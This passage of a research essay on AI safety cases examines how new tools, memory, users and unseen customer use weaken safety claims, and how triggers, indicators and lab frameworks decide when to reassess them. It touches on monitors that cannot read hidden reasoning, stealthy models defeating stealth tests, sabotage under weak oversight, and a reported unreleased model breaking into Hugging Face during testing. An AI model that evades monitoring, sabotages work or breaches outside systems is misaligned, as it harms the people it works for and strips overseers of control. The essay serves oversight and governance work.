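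Memory makes models better at long tasks, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but it can also make them harder to monitor. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, the model carries over only notes from one move to the next, and anyone can read them. The provider adapter carries over reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. If a developer made a similar change, a monitor that relied on reading the agent's notes would need to be tested again.

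A developer who adds memory should also check whether the alignment evidence came only from fresh sessions. If so, that evidence does not cover an agent with three months of notes, some of which other agents wrote.

### Uses the developer cannot see

Anthropic admits that it knows less about how outsiders use Opus 4.6 than about its own use. It expects substantial use by the general public, major governments and large technology companies, including some rival AI developers. In the same report, Anthropic ties the risk of serious sabotage to how models are used. It considers sabotage very unlikely if people always check and rework what a model produces and the model is unreliable at complex technical work, but highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with very little oversight, as a senior employee would.

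The amount of human review can therefore move the answer across most of the scale, and outside Anthropic the customer decides how much review there is. A customer may begin with a careful trial, cut the number of reviewers after a good quarter and never tell the developer. If the developer is allowed to read the log files, it could see the requests but not whether anybody checked the model's answers before acting on them.

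An inability claim can still hold if the tests used tools and a scaffold at least as good as anything a customer is likely to build. Safeguards on the developer's servers also still work, as long as the customer's requests pass through them. But a claim about human oversight needs evidence from the customer. Without it, the developer must argue that the system would be safe without any review.

### Changes and claims compared

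Changes to tools, scaffolds and memory can generally weaken inability claims, while the number of users has fairly little effect on them. Almost any change, including growth in the number of users, can weaken claims about safeguards and oversight. In the table, "untouched" means the change gives no new reason to doubt the claim, assuming the claim was sound to begin with. When two changes happen together, reading their rows separately isn't enough.

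| Change | Inability | Safeguards | Alignment evidence | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Weaker, unless the tests included a similar tool | Weaker until monitors cover its calls | Weaker if it brings temptations the tests lacked | Weaker if reviewers can't see what it does |
| New scaffold with the same tools | Weaker if it supplies memory, feedback or better planning | Untouched if monitors still see whole tasks | Weaker if the model behaves differently in it | Weaker if work arrives faster than people can check it |
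| New surface | Untouched if it adds no tools or memory | Weaker until a red team has tested it there | Weaker | Weaker if approval works differently |
| Many more users of the same kind | Untouched | Weaker if staff can't handle the extra alerts, or if the claim assumes a number of attacks | Failure rate untouched, but more failures in total | Untouched if users check their own work; weaker if they share reviewers |
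| New kind of user | Weaker if the claim is about how much the model helps people | Weaker if they are more skilled or persistent attackers | Weaker if they set new kinds of task | Weaker if they review the work and lack the expertise |
| Users approve more actions automatically | Untouched if the tests ran without approvals | Automated safeguards untouched | Weaker if the good record comes from supervised use | Weaker |
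| Connection to new data or a public platform | Untouched if it supplies nothing the harmful task needs | Weaker if outsiders' text now reaches the model | Weaker, especially if the model reads its own output | Weaker if mistakes spread before anyone can react |
| Memory or shared state | Weaker for long tasks | Weaker if monitors check one session at a time | Weaker if the tests used only fresh sessions | Weaker if reviewers can't read what the system stores |
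| Use the developer can't see | Untouched if the tests used a setup at least as strong | Untouched only for safeguards on the developer's servers | Weaker | Unsupported without evidence from the customer |

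## Choosing the triggers for reopening a safety case

Knowing that a new tool weakens a claim is useful only if somebody re-examines the claim, ideally before the tool does any harm. Triggers are the conditions under which they must do so. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues still considered it an open question when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Regulators and engineers in other industries have worked on this question for much longer, and AI developers can borrow a lot from their rules.

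*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without a defined way of keeping it valid. It proposes three remedies. Re-evaluation triggers are conditions that oblige the developer to reassess the case, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new intelligence about threats. Monitoring and feedback means collecting operational data, including near misses, and using it to update the list of hazards and the estimate of remaining risk. Validity boundaries are the conditions under which the safety case stops holding, stated in terms of the model version, the deployment context and capability thresholds.

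Once a product crosses a validity boundary, nobody may rely on the safety case's old conclusion. A trigger only means that someone has to review the safety case, and they may find nothing wrong. Triggers should therefore sit some way inside the boundaries, so that the company has time to prepare a new argument, if it needs one, before it loses the old one.

The proposal is only a few lines long and doesn't explain how to set a threshold, who should respond or what they should do. None of its example triggers is a date, although the reviewers ask developers to state how long a safety case should last. Adding dates gives four kinds of trigger: dates, planned changes, measured values and outside information.

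### Calendar dates

The operator of a British offshore oil or gas installation must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years. According to *Thorough Reviews*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the five years run from the regulator's acceptance of the case or from the last thorough review. Revising the case for a particular change does not restart the five-year period, because the regulator then assesses only the parts that the change affects. An AI developer could easily mistake such a revision for a full review. A company that reruns its cyber tests for a new browser tool may think the whole safety case is up to date, even though nobody has checked the assumptions about users or memory since the launch.

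The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) describes what a review should cover. Reviewers should re-examine the basic assumptions and judge the cumulative effect of several years of changes, including those that seemed too minor to matter at the time. They should also look for temporary repairs that nobody plans to replace and safety systems that staff have overridden for long periods. An AI company would probably find similar problems, such as a one-week access exception from March that is still in force in November. Under the guide, at least the review leader should be independent of the people who routinely revise the case.

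Review dates are easy to observe and hard to dispute. Scheduled reviews catch gradual drift and unreported changes, but they miss problems that arise between reviews. According to the guide, a thorough review must not replace monitoring the safety case and revising it when necessary. The review is also a weaker check than it sounds, because the regulator acknowledges a summary of it but does not formally assess or accept it.

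Five years is far too long for an AI product. The four months in Google DeepMind's case and the one year in Balesni and colleagues' example are more realistic, but neither comes with much justification. A developer could choose the interval by asking which assumptions no other trigger covers and how quickly those could fail.

### Planned changes

Planned changes, such as a new tool, surface, user group or model version, are the easiest to catch in time because somebody has to decide to make them. Deciding which of them should reopen the safety case is harder. Engineers will avoid calling their work a change if every edit reopens the case, and will classify most changes as minor if only "major" ones do.

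European railway law has a method for this, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). It covers technical, operational and organisational changes. Whoever proposes a change first asks whether it affects safety at all. If it does, they judge its significance by six criteria:

- the worst credible consequence if the changed system fails
- how novel the change is, both for the industry and for the organisation making it
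- how complex it is
- whether the organisation will be able to monitor it and intervene
- whether the organisation can go back to the old system
- what it amounts to together with other recent safety-related changes that nobody judged significant.

A significant change goes through a full risk management process, which an independent body then assesses. The European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble that the proposer applies its own safety method to other changes. The proposer also records why each of these changes was not significant.

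Suppose a company wants its assistant to send the emails that it has so far only drafted. Many products can do this, but it may be new to this company, and the regulation counts both kinds of novelty. The company can withdraw the tool within minutes but can't recall emails already sent, so an AI developer should ask whether the effects of a change can be reversed, as well as whether the change can. The last criterion may matter most. If the company gave the assistant access to customer files a month ago, it may have judged that change insignificant because the assistant had no way to send the files anywhere. The email tool would provide one, but someone assessing it will notice the connection only if the company recorded the earlier decision.

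The criteria have no weights, so two experts could reach different answers. The person who judges the change usually also wants it to go ahead.

British offshore law uses the broader idea of a material change. Official guidance, quoted on the *Health & Safety* page of the industry's trade association, OEUK, describes this as a change to the basis on which the regulator accepted the safety case. The idea carries over well to AI because it resembles the earlier test of whether a claim's evidence depended on what changed. But it leaves a lot to judgement, and in *Material change to a safety case* (2011), written under an earlier version of the law, the regulator, HSE, noted that some operators still had difficulty deciding what was material.

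The offshore regulator's examples of material changes include an obvious one, a larger quantity of oil and gas on board, and less obvious ones, such as a new owner with a different management system, a major change of contractor and use beyond the original design life. They also include new risk controls, so an operator can't skip the question just because it expects a change to make the platform safer. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's move from manual approval to auto mode in Claude Code would be a material change even if it reduced the risk. The regulator can challenge an operator's decision that a change is not material, which partly makes up for letting operators judge their own changes.

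Some triggers leave no room for judgement. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, moving a production installation to a new location is always a material change, even if the installation itself stays the same. This is the closest the older rules come to rejecting the fixed-context premise outright. Drilling and other well operations, by contrast, never count as material changes under this rule. An AI developer could similarly list changes that always reopen the safety case, such as a new deployment surface, and changes that never do, such as a new colour scheme.

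The operator must send the regulator the revised safety case at least three months in advance, or six weeks for operations that involve several installations together, unless the regulator allows a shorter period. The revision takes effect only once the regulator has accepted it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a faster arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, for medical devices that contain AI. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what their effects will be. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the changes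 must stay within the device's intended use, that a departure from the plan requires a new submission, and that the manufacturer must assess the changes both individually and together.

A plan for future changes lets a developer do much of the safety work in advance. For example, a safety case might argue that read-only connectors to certain kinds of data are safe to add if each one passes a set of prompt injection tests and the monitors cover it. Each new connector would then have to meet those conditions, but would not need a new argument. A plan that just allowed "improvements to tools" would be too vague to be useful.

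Triggers for planned changes miss unplanned ones, such as reviewers gradually paying less attention. They also fail when the people planning a change don't tell the people who maintain the safety analysis.

### Two aircraft accidents

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS was originally designed to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees at a time. After this change, a false reading from a single sensor was enough to activate it.

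The *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had sent to the US aviation regulator still gave the old figure of 0.6 degrees. The US transport department's inspector general later found that the regulator's flight test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers did not. False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

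The increase in how far MCAS could move the stabiliser was a planned change to a number that engineers could look up, so a trigger to reopen the analysis whenever that number rose would have been easy to write. The change also undermined Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, because larger and repeated movements left them much less room for error. Anyone who checked only whether the software worked as designed would have missed this problem.

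In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct. The danger had built up through design decisions made years apart. The duct was part of the original aircraft, but a cooling system added in the 1970s kept it hot for long periods in flight. Mid-air refuelling, added in the 1980s, could make a fuel tank overflow. An assessment of the refuelling equipment alone could easily have missed the duct.

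Contractors and the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2002 and 2005, long after these modifications, but it missed the danger. Haddon-Cave blamed this partly on a widespread assumption that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for decades. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that safety cases can turn into a bureaucratic exercise. Reopening a safety case is only useful if the people who do it are prepared to find that it is wrong. A trigger would not have been enough for the Nimrod, because people did examine the aircraft's hazards and still didn't examine this one properly.

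### Measured values

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, so the developer needs measurements to detect them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, uses safety performance indicators for this. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair.

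This definition excludes a lot of data. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough or terrible, depending on what the car's other sensors detect, so the miss rate needs a threshold that accounts for those sensors. Smooth cornering matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with safety. An AI company's count of refused requests would not qualify until someone connected it to a claim and decided what number would cast doubt on that claim.

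*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which record things that have already gone wrong, such as crashes, from leading indicators, which give a warning beforehand, such as a fail-safe activating unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. For catastrophic risks from AI, lagging indicators are close to useless, because the first event they record may be the one the safety case was supposed to rule out. Leading indicators for an AI assistant might include the time reviewers spend on each item and the number of tool calls missing from the log.

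Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If incidents occur independently and at exactly that rate, a fleet that has driven 50 million kilometres has a 39% chance of at least one, so a single incident is weak evidence against the claim. The chance of three or more is only about 1.4%, so three would be a good reason to doubt it. Nobody could see this from the records of one car. Similarly, each of three customers might dismiss a strange action by an AI agent as a one-off, while a developer who had all three reports would see a pattern.

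Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be false even when all its indicators look fine, that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have its own indicator, and that a warning may come too late to prevent the harm. With AI, it is also often the case that nobody knows the right answer. Habli and colleagues point out that this makes an image classifier's performance hard to measure in use. The error rate of an assistant that summarises contracts is just as hard to measure unless somebody checks the summaries against the contracts.

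### Outside information

A safety case can become wrong even if the product and its users stay the same. A researcher may publish a new jailbreak, or an accident at another company may reveal that a common safeguard doesn't work. Under the offshore inspection guide, each thorough review should consider major accidents elsewhere, such as the Deepwater Horizon disaster, as well as safety alerts, new research and new standards. An AI developer can't leave such news until the next periodic review, because attackers may start using a published jailbreak the same day.

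A workable trigger specifies what to look for, which claim it affects and who has to look. "New information about attacks" would be a poor trigger because some appears every day. Instead, the security team might check every week for attacks that work on the supplier's model, because these affect the claim about safeguards. For an inability claim, someone could track the best results from public scaffolds, as Goemans and colleagues suggested. Recording the reports that the team read and dismissed is also useful, because several minor reports may point to the same weakness. Railways record insignificant changes for the same reason.

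Relevant news won't always be about AI. The reviewers used the CrowdStrike failure, which was not an AI incident, against Google DeepMind's claim about human oversight. Someone who followed only AI incidents would not have made that connection.

This kind of trigger cannot respond to unpublished attacks or to near misses that other companies do not disclose. It also depends on the reader's honesty, because readers may be tempted to find a reason why another company's accident could not happen at their own.

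### The tests of a good trigger

A commitment such as "The company will review the safety case if use of the assistant changes significantly" would probably never lead to a review, because nobody could tell when the condition had been met or whose job it was to act.

A good trigger is something that a particular person can observe with the information they receive. For example, a manager can see that half of the reviewers now approve letters in under ten seconds, but nobody can directly observe that the reviewers have become complacent.

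Where possible, the trigger should fire before the change takes effect. For a planned change, the company can build the trigger into its permissions process, so that nobody can switch on the email tool until the safety review is finished. Gradual changes need an early warning, because a company that waits until the measured value reaches the limit of its evidence will be beyond that limit while it reassesses the case and acts. If L is the highest value that the evidence supports, g is the fastest weekly growth the company expects, and d is the number of weeks it needs to reassess and act, the trigger should be no higher than L − gd.

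The threshold should be based on the claim's margin, meaning how much extra risk there can be before the claim no longer holds. The developer works out this margin, and then how far the measured value could move before adding that much risk. If the claim is that people catch the assistant's mistakes, the limit on their workload should be based on evidence about how many letters a person can check properly. Last year's average plus 20% would have no such basis. If nobody can estimate the margin, it is more honest to use a simple event as the trigger, such as the assistant gaining any tool that can send a message, than to invent a percentage.

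Finally, each trigger needs an owner and a consequence. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case describe how a company might notice an anomaly and still delay a shutdown because nobody is sure who has the authority, whether the incident is real or whether safety outweighs other goals. The owner should have the power to stop the change, and should preferably not be the manager whose launch depends on it. The consequence should apply automatically while the owner investigates. After the Lion Air crash, the US regulator ordered airlines to update pilots' instructions for dealing with the fault, but the 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

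A trigger doesn't always have to lead to a shutdown. Ratiu and colleagues describe a range of responses for driverless cars, from lower speeds to a smaller operating area to grounding the whole fleet. An AI assistant could similarly lose one tool, go back to drafting emails without sending them, or stop accepting new users.

For the insurance company's assistant described earlier, the four kinds of trigger might look like this:

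| Kind | Trigger | Owner | Consequence until the review is finished | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Six months since the last full review | Head of risk | No new features | A dangerous change in the second month |
| Planned change | A request for any tool that can send, pay or delete | Safety lead | The tool stays off | A change that the model's supplier makes without notice |
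| Measured value | The number of users, or of letters per handler, reaches its early-warning level | Head of claims operations | No new accounts | Careless reviewing at a normal workload |
| Outside information | A published attack that hides instructions in documents and works on the supplier's model | Security lead | The assistant stops reading files from outside the company | An attack that nobody has published |

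### Where the comparison with other industries fails

AI products change far more often than oil platforms. A three-month notice period makes sense for an installation that may undergo a few material changes in a decade. By contrast, OpenAI planned to widen access to GPT-6 Astra within days. A developer that had to wait three months for every new connector would either fall far behind or stop classifying connectors as changes to avoid the wait.

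The FDA's approach suits this pace better, but it depends on the device having a narrow intended use. Software that looks for tumours in scans still does the same job after an update. A general assistant is intended to help with almost anything, so requiring changes to stay within its intended use would exclude very little. An AI developer would have to limit its plan in other ways, for example to certain tools, kinds of data and groups of users.

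A harder problem is that the affordances of an AI product depend partly on third parties. The operator of an oil platform generally knows what is attached to it, but an assistant with a web browser gains a new affordance whenever a shop or bank starts accepting orders from AI agents on its website. Neither the developer nor the customer has changed anything, so no planned-change trigger fires.

Railway law deals with third parties partly by making whoever proposes a change responsible for the risks that its suppliers and their subcontractors introduce. The proposer can require them by contract to take part in risk management. AI companies could do the same, for instance by requiring a model supplier to announce updates, or business customers to report how much of the assistant's work a person checks. But a company can't sign a contract with every website its assistant visits. The remaining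 options are to restrict the assistant to a list of approved sites or to test it with stronger affordances than any site now offers.

Some AI users deliberately look for gaps in the rules. If a company investigates any account with more than 50 blocked requests, an attacker who learns of the limit can spread the requests over several accounts. Thresholds that protect against misuse should therefore be partly secret, or cover patterns across many accounts.

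AI developers can often switch off a tool for every user within minutes, while an oil company might need months to undo a modification. A late trigger therefore matters less for AI, provided that the harm develops slowly and the model runs on the developer's servers. Developers lose this control once people have downloaded the model.

### Triggers and continuous monitoring

Because AI products change often, a developer might prefer to drop most triggers and monitor the product continuously. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which changes are significant, and it can reveal a dangerous combination of two changes that separate teams approved. It can also respond very quickly. Habli and colleagues describe aircraft systems that monitor an AI component and switch to a conventional one if the AI component's performance falls below a threshold.

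Monitoring detects the effects of a change only after it has been made. That may be acceptable for a new writing style, but if an agent has just gained the power to transfer money, the first sign of a problem could be a loss. Monitoring is also poor evidence for an inability claim. If the logs contain no working malware, the model may be unable to write it, or nobody may have asked. Finding out requires testing the model, and something has to trigger that test.

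Continuous testing partly solves this, but the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case warn that tests also become unreliable over time. A sufficiently stealthy model would, by definition, defeat the tests for stealth. The reviewers found no plan for noticing when the tests had stopped working.

A developer needs monitoring to get measured values on which to base triggers, and needs triggers to ensure that someone has to act on the monitoring results. If a developer can't do both thoroughly, it should require a review before any change that could do serious or irreversible damage, and rely more on monitoring for changes that are gradual and easy to undo.

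The triggers may also be inadequate. Ratiu and colleagues suggest meta-indicators, which detect serious losses that occur without a warning from any lower-level indicator. An AI developer could keep a list of every incident, near miss and unrecorded change discovered without a trigger firing. Each entry would be a reason to revise the triggers as well as the safety case.

UL 4600 also requires developers to consider updating their indicators whenever they update the software. Otherwise, an indicator can stay within its limits after it has stopped measuring anything useful. For example, if the insurer's assistant began sending routine letters without approval, there would be fewer letters for each handler to approve. Handlers would appear to have more time to check the assistant's work, even though much of that work no longer reached them.

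## Triggers in company frameworks and risk reports

Among the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only OpenAI's clearly makes a change of deployment sufficient reason for a new assessment. The other two companies mostly wait for a more capable model before reassessing. All three companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. Their duties under AI law are separate.

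### Rules based on compute and elapsed time

The earliest frameworks measured change mainly by the computation used to train a model. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's framework called for tests after a fourfold increase or three months' worth of improvements made after training. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

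Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, it would double in 3.8 months, quadruple in 7.6 and grow sixfold in 9.8, so the time limits at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would usually have come first.

A compute trigger is easy to observe, because developers know how much compute they use in training. But it can't detect a change in the deployment context, since connecting a model to a million bank accounts takes no training. The time limits did a little better, because a scheduled test can pick up new scaffolds and prompting methods that accumulate over the months.

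Anthropic (2026) admits on the policy's web page that it finished one round of evaluations three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval between evaluations to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. The current policy has no compute trigger.

### Whether a change of deployment is enough

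Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. A risk report assesses catastrophic risk from a developer's models and is the closest thing now in use to a full safety case. Each report describes the company as of a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. It includes every model publicly available on that date, and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report.

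Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of discovering that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models do.

If Anthropic let one of its existing public models make payments from users' bank accounts, the model would, on an ordinary reading, be no more capable than before, so Anthropic wouldn't have to produce a new analysis until its next regular report. The rule for internal models is about risk, which new access alone can raise, so giving an existing model control over the training of its successor might trigger a new analysis. But the rule compares one model with others, and it is unclear whether a model that Anthropic has already analysed can trigger it again by gaining permissions,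 which Anthropic could settle by adding a sentence to the policy.

The omission is surprising because the policy accounts for deployment elsewhere. Its table of thresholds has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and the misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model that already had the capacity could cross this threshold just because people came to depend on it. Anthropic would then have to discuss the threshold in its next risk report, but that report might be months away.

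Anthropic also promises either to keep its safeguards as a risk report describes them or to track noteworthy changes and disclose them, generally in the next risk report. It says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. This rule is reasonable for a change such as switching off a monitor, but it doesn't cover a company that triples the number of agents while keeping the same monitors.

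Someone at Anthropic probably reviews large changes in advance. Under the policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions and reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. The policy does not list which decisions are relevant, so outsiders can't tell whether a new connector would need the officer's approval.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more direct about changes in deployment. It applies to new and updated deployments that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. One example is a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. The change counts if OpenAI's existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies as a result.

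This clause comes very close to rejecting the fixed-context premise. Its main weakness is that someone has to work out whether the old report still applies before knowing whether they must reassess it, and that may take most of the effort of a reassessment. Operators of British oil platforms have the same difficulty deciding which changes are "material", but a regulator can challenge their answer, whereas OpenAI makes the decision itself. The clause also fits planned changes much better than gradual ones, such as users ceasing to check the output.

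Some of the framework's thresholds also depend on deployment. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. At the High level, which is below Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". So an increase in scale can create a new requirement even if the model stays the same, although OpenAI doesn't give a number for "large-scale".

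A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These describe failures of validity conditions, which are the conditions that must hold for a safety case's conclusion to apply. OpenAI also treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because scaffolds improve. This sensibly corrects any inability argument based on one scaffold, but it doesn't establish how far the model's capabilities might exceed the lower bound.

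According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must also revise its reports on a model if new integrations increase the risk, and reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Few company documents name integrations as a trigger. However, OpenAI may not know when a customer creates a new integration, for example by connecting the model to a hospital's records.

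Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. One immediate reason was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The other was early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which OpenAI describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

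OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a company uses an estimate of a model's capability to decide how closely to monitor it, it will monitor too little whenever the estimate is too low. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI made it compulsory for all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, it also applied the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This second rule depends on an affordance, access to tools, as well as on the model, so it would start to apply as soon as someone gave Astra a tool.

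OpenAI kept using the existing framework while it worked on the new one. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, it classed Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. Anyone assessing a later OpenAI product should check whether the new framework still contains the clause on deployment conditions, which is the clearest deployment trigger in any of the three companies' frameworks.

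The triggers in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026 version) depend more on capability. Its rule for later external releases, described earlier, applies when the model's capabilities rise materially. The company also sets alert thresholds for its tests. When a model reaches one, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to the 2025 version of the framework as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies. Moving a model from a chat app to a browser would not normally trigger either the release rule or the response-plan review by itself.

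Deployment matters in one part of Google DeepMind's framework, the periodic assessments of misalignment risk, which cover high-risk internal deployments. However, these assessments don't cover a risky internal deployment if the model is below the set level of stealth and situational awareness.

| Framework | What leads to a reassessment | Is a change of deployment enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Three to six months; a significantly more capable public model; an internal model with significantly greater risks | For public models, only at the next regular report. For internal models, possibly, if new access greatly increases the risk |
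| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A new or updated deployment that might reach a threshold no existing safeguards report deals with | Yes, if the change is significant and the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | A material rise in capability that could undermine the earlier acceptance of risk | Not explicitly, though periodic assessments look at risky internal deployments once a model is stealthy and aware enough |

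### Partial reassessments for new products

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. When OpenAI puts a model it has already assessed into a new product, it often publishes a short addendum to the old card. In some cases it has assessed a product separately. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists releases for which OpenAI published findings, including models such as GPT-4.5 and two agents built on its models, Operator and deep research.

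Operator used a web browser on the user's behalf. In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind it with a version of o3, which already had a system card. OpenAI's addendum to that card focused on what an agent in a browser might do wrong, such as carrying out a harmful task, acting without asking for confirmation or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. According to the addendum, the agent had no direct access to a coding environment or a terminal, even though o3 was good at writing code.

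In the notation used earlier, the system card provides evidence about R(M, D0), and an addendum covers the difference between D0 and D1. An addendum takes much less work than starting again and can be ready on the day the product launches. The remark about the terminal is especially useful because a later reader can compare it with the product. Two months afterwards, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined a browser with a terminal. OpenAI wrote a full system card for the agent and, as a precaution, treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The agent also ran on a newly trained model, so the terminal was only part of the reason for a fresh assessment.

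An addendum can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI launched its cloud coding agent, Codex, on 16 May 2025 with no internet access while it worked on a task. On 3 June, OpenAI began letting users turn internet access on. Any argument that hidden instructions on web pages couldn't reach the agent during a task would have held for only 18 days.

Addenda also tend to accompany launches. Like other triggers for planned changes, they therefore miss gradual drift, and a series of them can miss a dangerous combination if each covers only its own product. They work best alongside an occasional full review.

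### What happens when a safety case may be wrong

OpenAI went further in its rules for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, says that a company should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

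OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines cover three technical areas, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The first is training the model to behave well, including finding and fixing tasks that reward cheating and checking whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second is containment, including hardening the sandbox and the research systems around it, attacking them regularly to find weaknesses, and keeping records that nobody can alter. The third is live monitoring. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

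Someone other than the writer of the safety case then writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of training also have their responsibility for the case and for any incident counted in their performance reviews. These are strong protections against a safety case that only confirms what the company already wanted to do, although everyone with a veto works for the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives their leaders a reason to avoid delays.

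When a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate a safety case, the guidelines also require the company to immediately start a prepared plan for pausing all affected training runs. The company must do this even if it hasn't proved that the case has failed. Under most of the other rules described above, the developer carries on as before until it has finished a new analysis.

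"All the affected runs" is also a demanding requirement, because a flaw in one sandbox could undermine the safety cases for a dozen runs, and the company needs to know which cases relied on it. If each case lists its assumptions about the setting in a standard form, staff can search for them. Otherwise, they have to read a dozen long documents while the runs continue.

OpenAI wrote the guidelines for training, where a pause would mostly delay its own researchers. Pausing a product would affect paying customers, some of whom may depend on it for medical or financial work. The same rule would therefore be too broad for deployment, but a narrower version could work. If a flaw undermined the argument for one connector, the company could switch off that connector everywhere while it investigated. As of late September, according to 卜, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally.

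### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

Anthropic has published several risk reports since 2025, and they show how a company defines the scope of such an argument in practice.

The 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 had a section on its scope of applicability, which extended the conclusions to Opus 4.1, a modest update, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Both of those models were already on the market when the report came out in late October. Anthropic stated clearly which models it had assessed and acknowledged that it had left out its newest ones. But the section defined its scope by model, so Opus 4.1 would have stayed on the list even if Anthropic had connected it to a payment system in November.

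METR, which reviewed the pilot, agreed with Anthropic on the scope. Their judgement was reasonable for model changes, since an incremental update needs less new evidence than a new generation of models. But it does not show that the conclusions would still hold if the tools or users changed.

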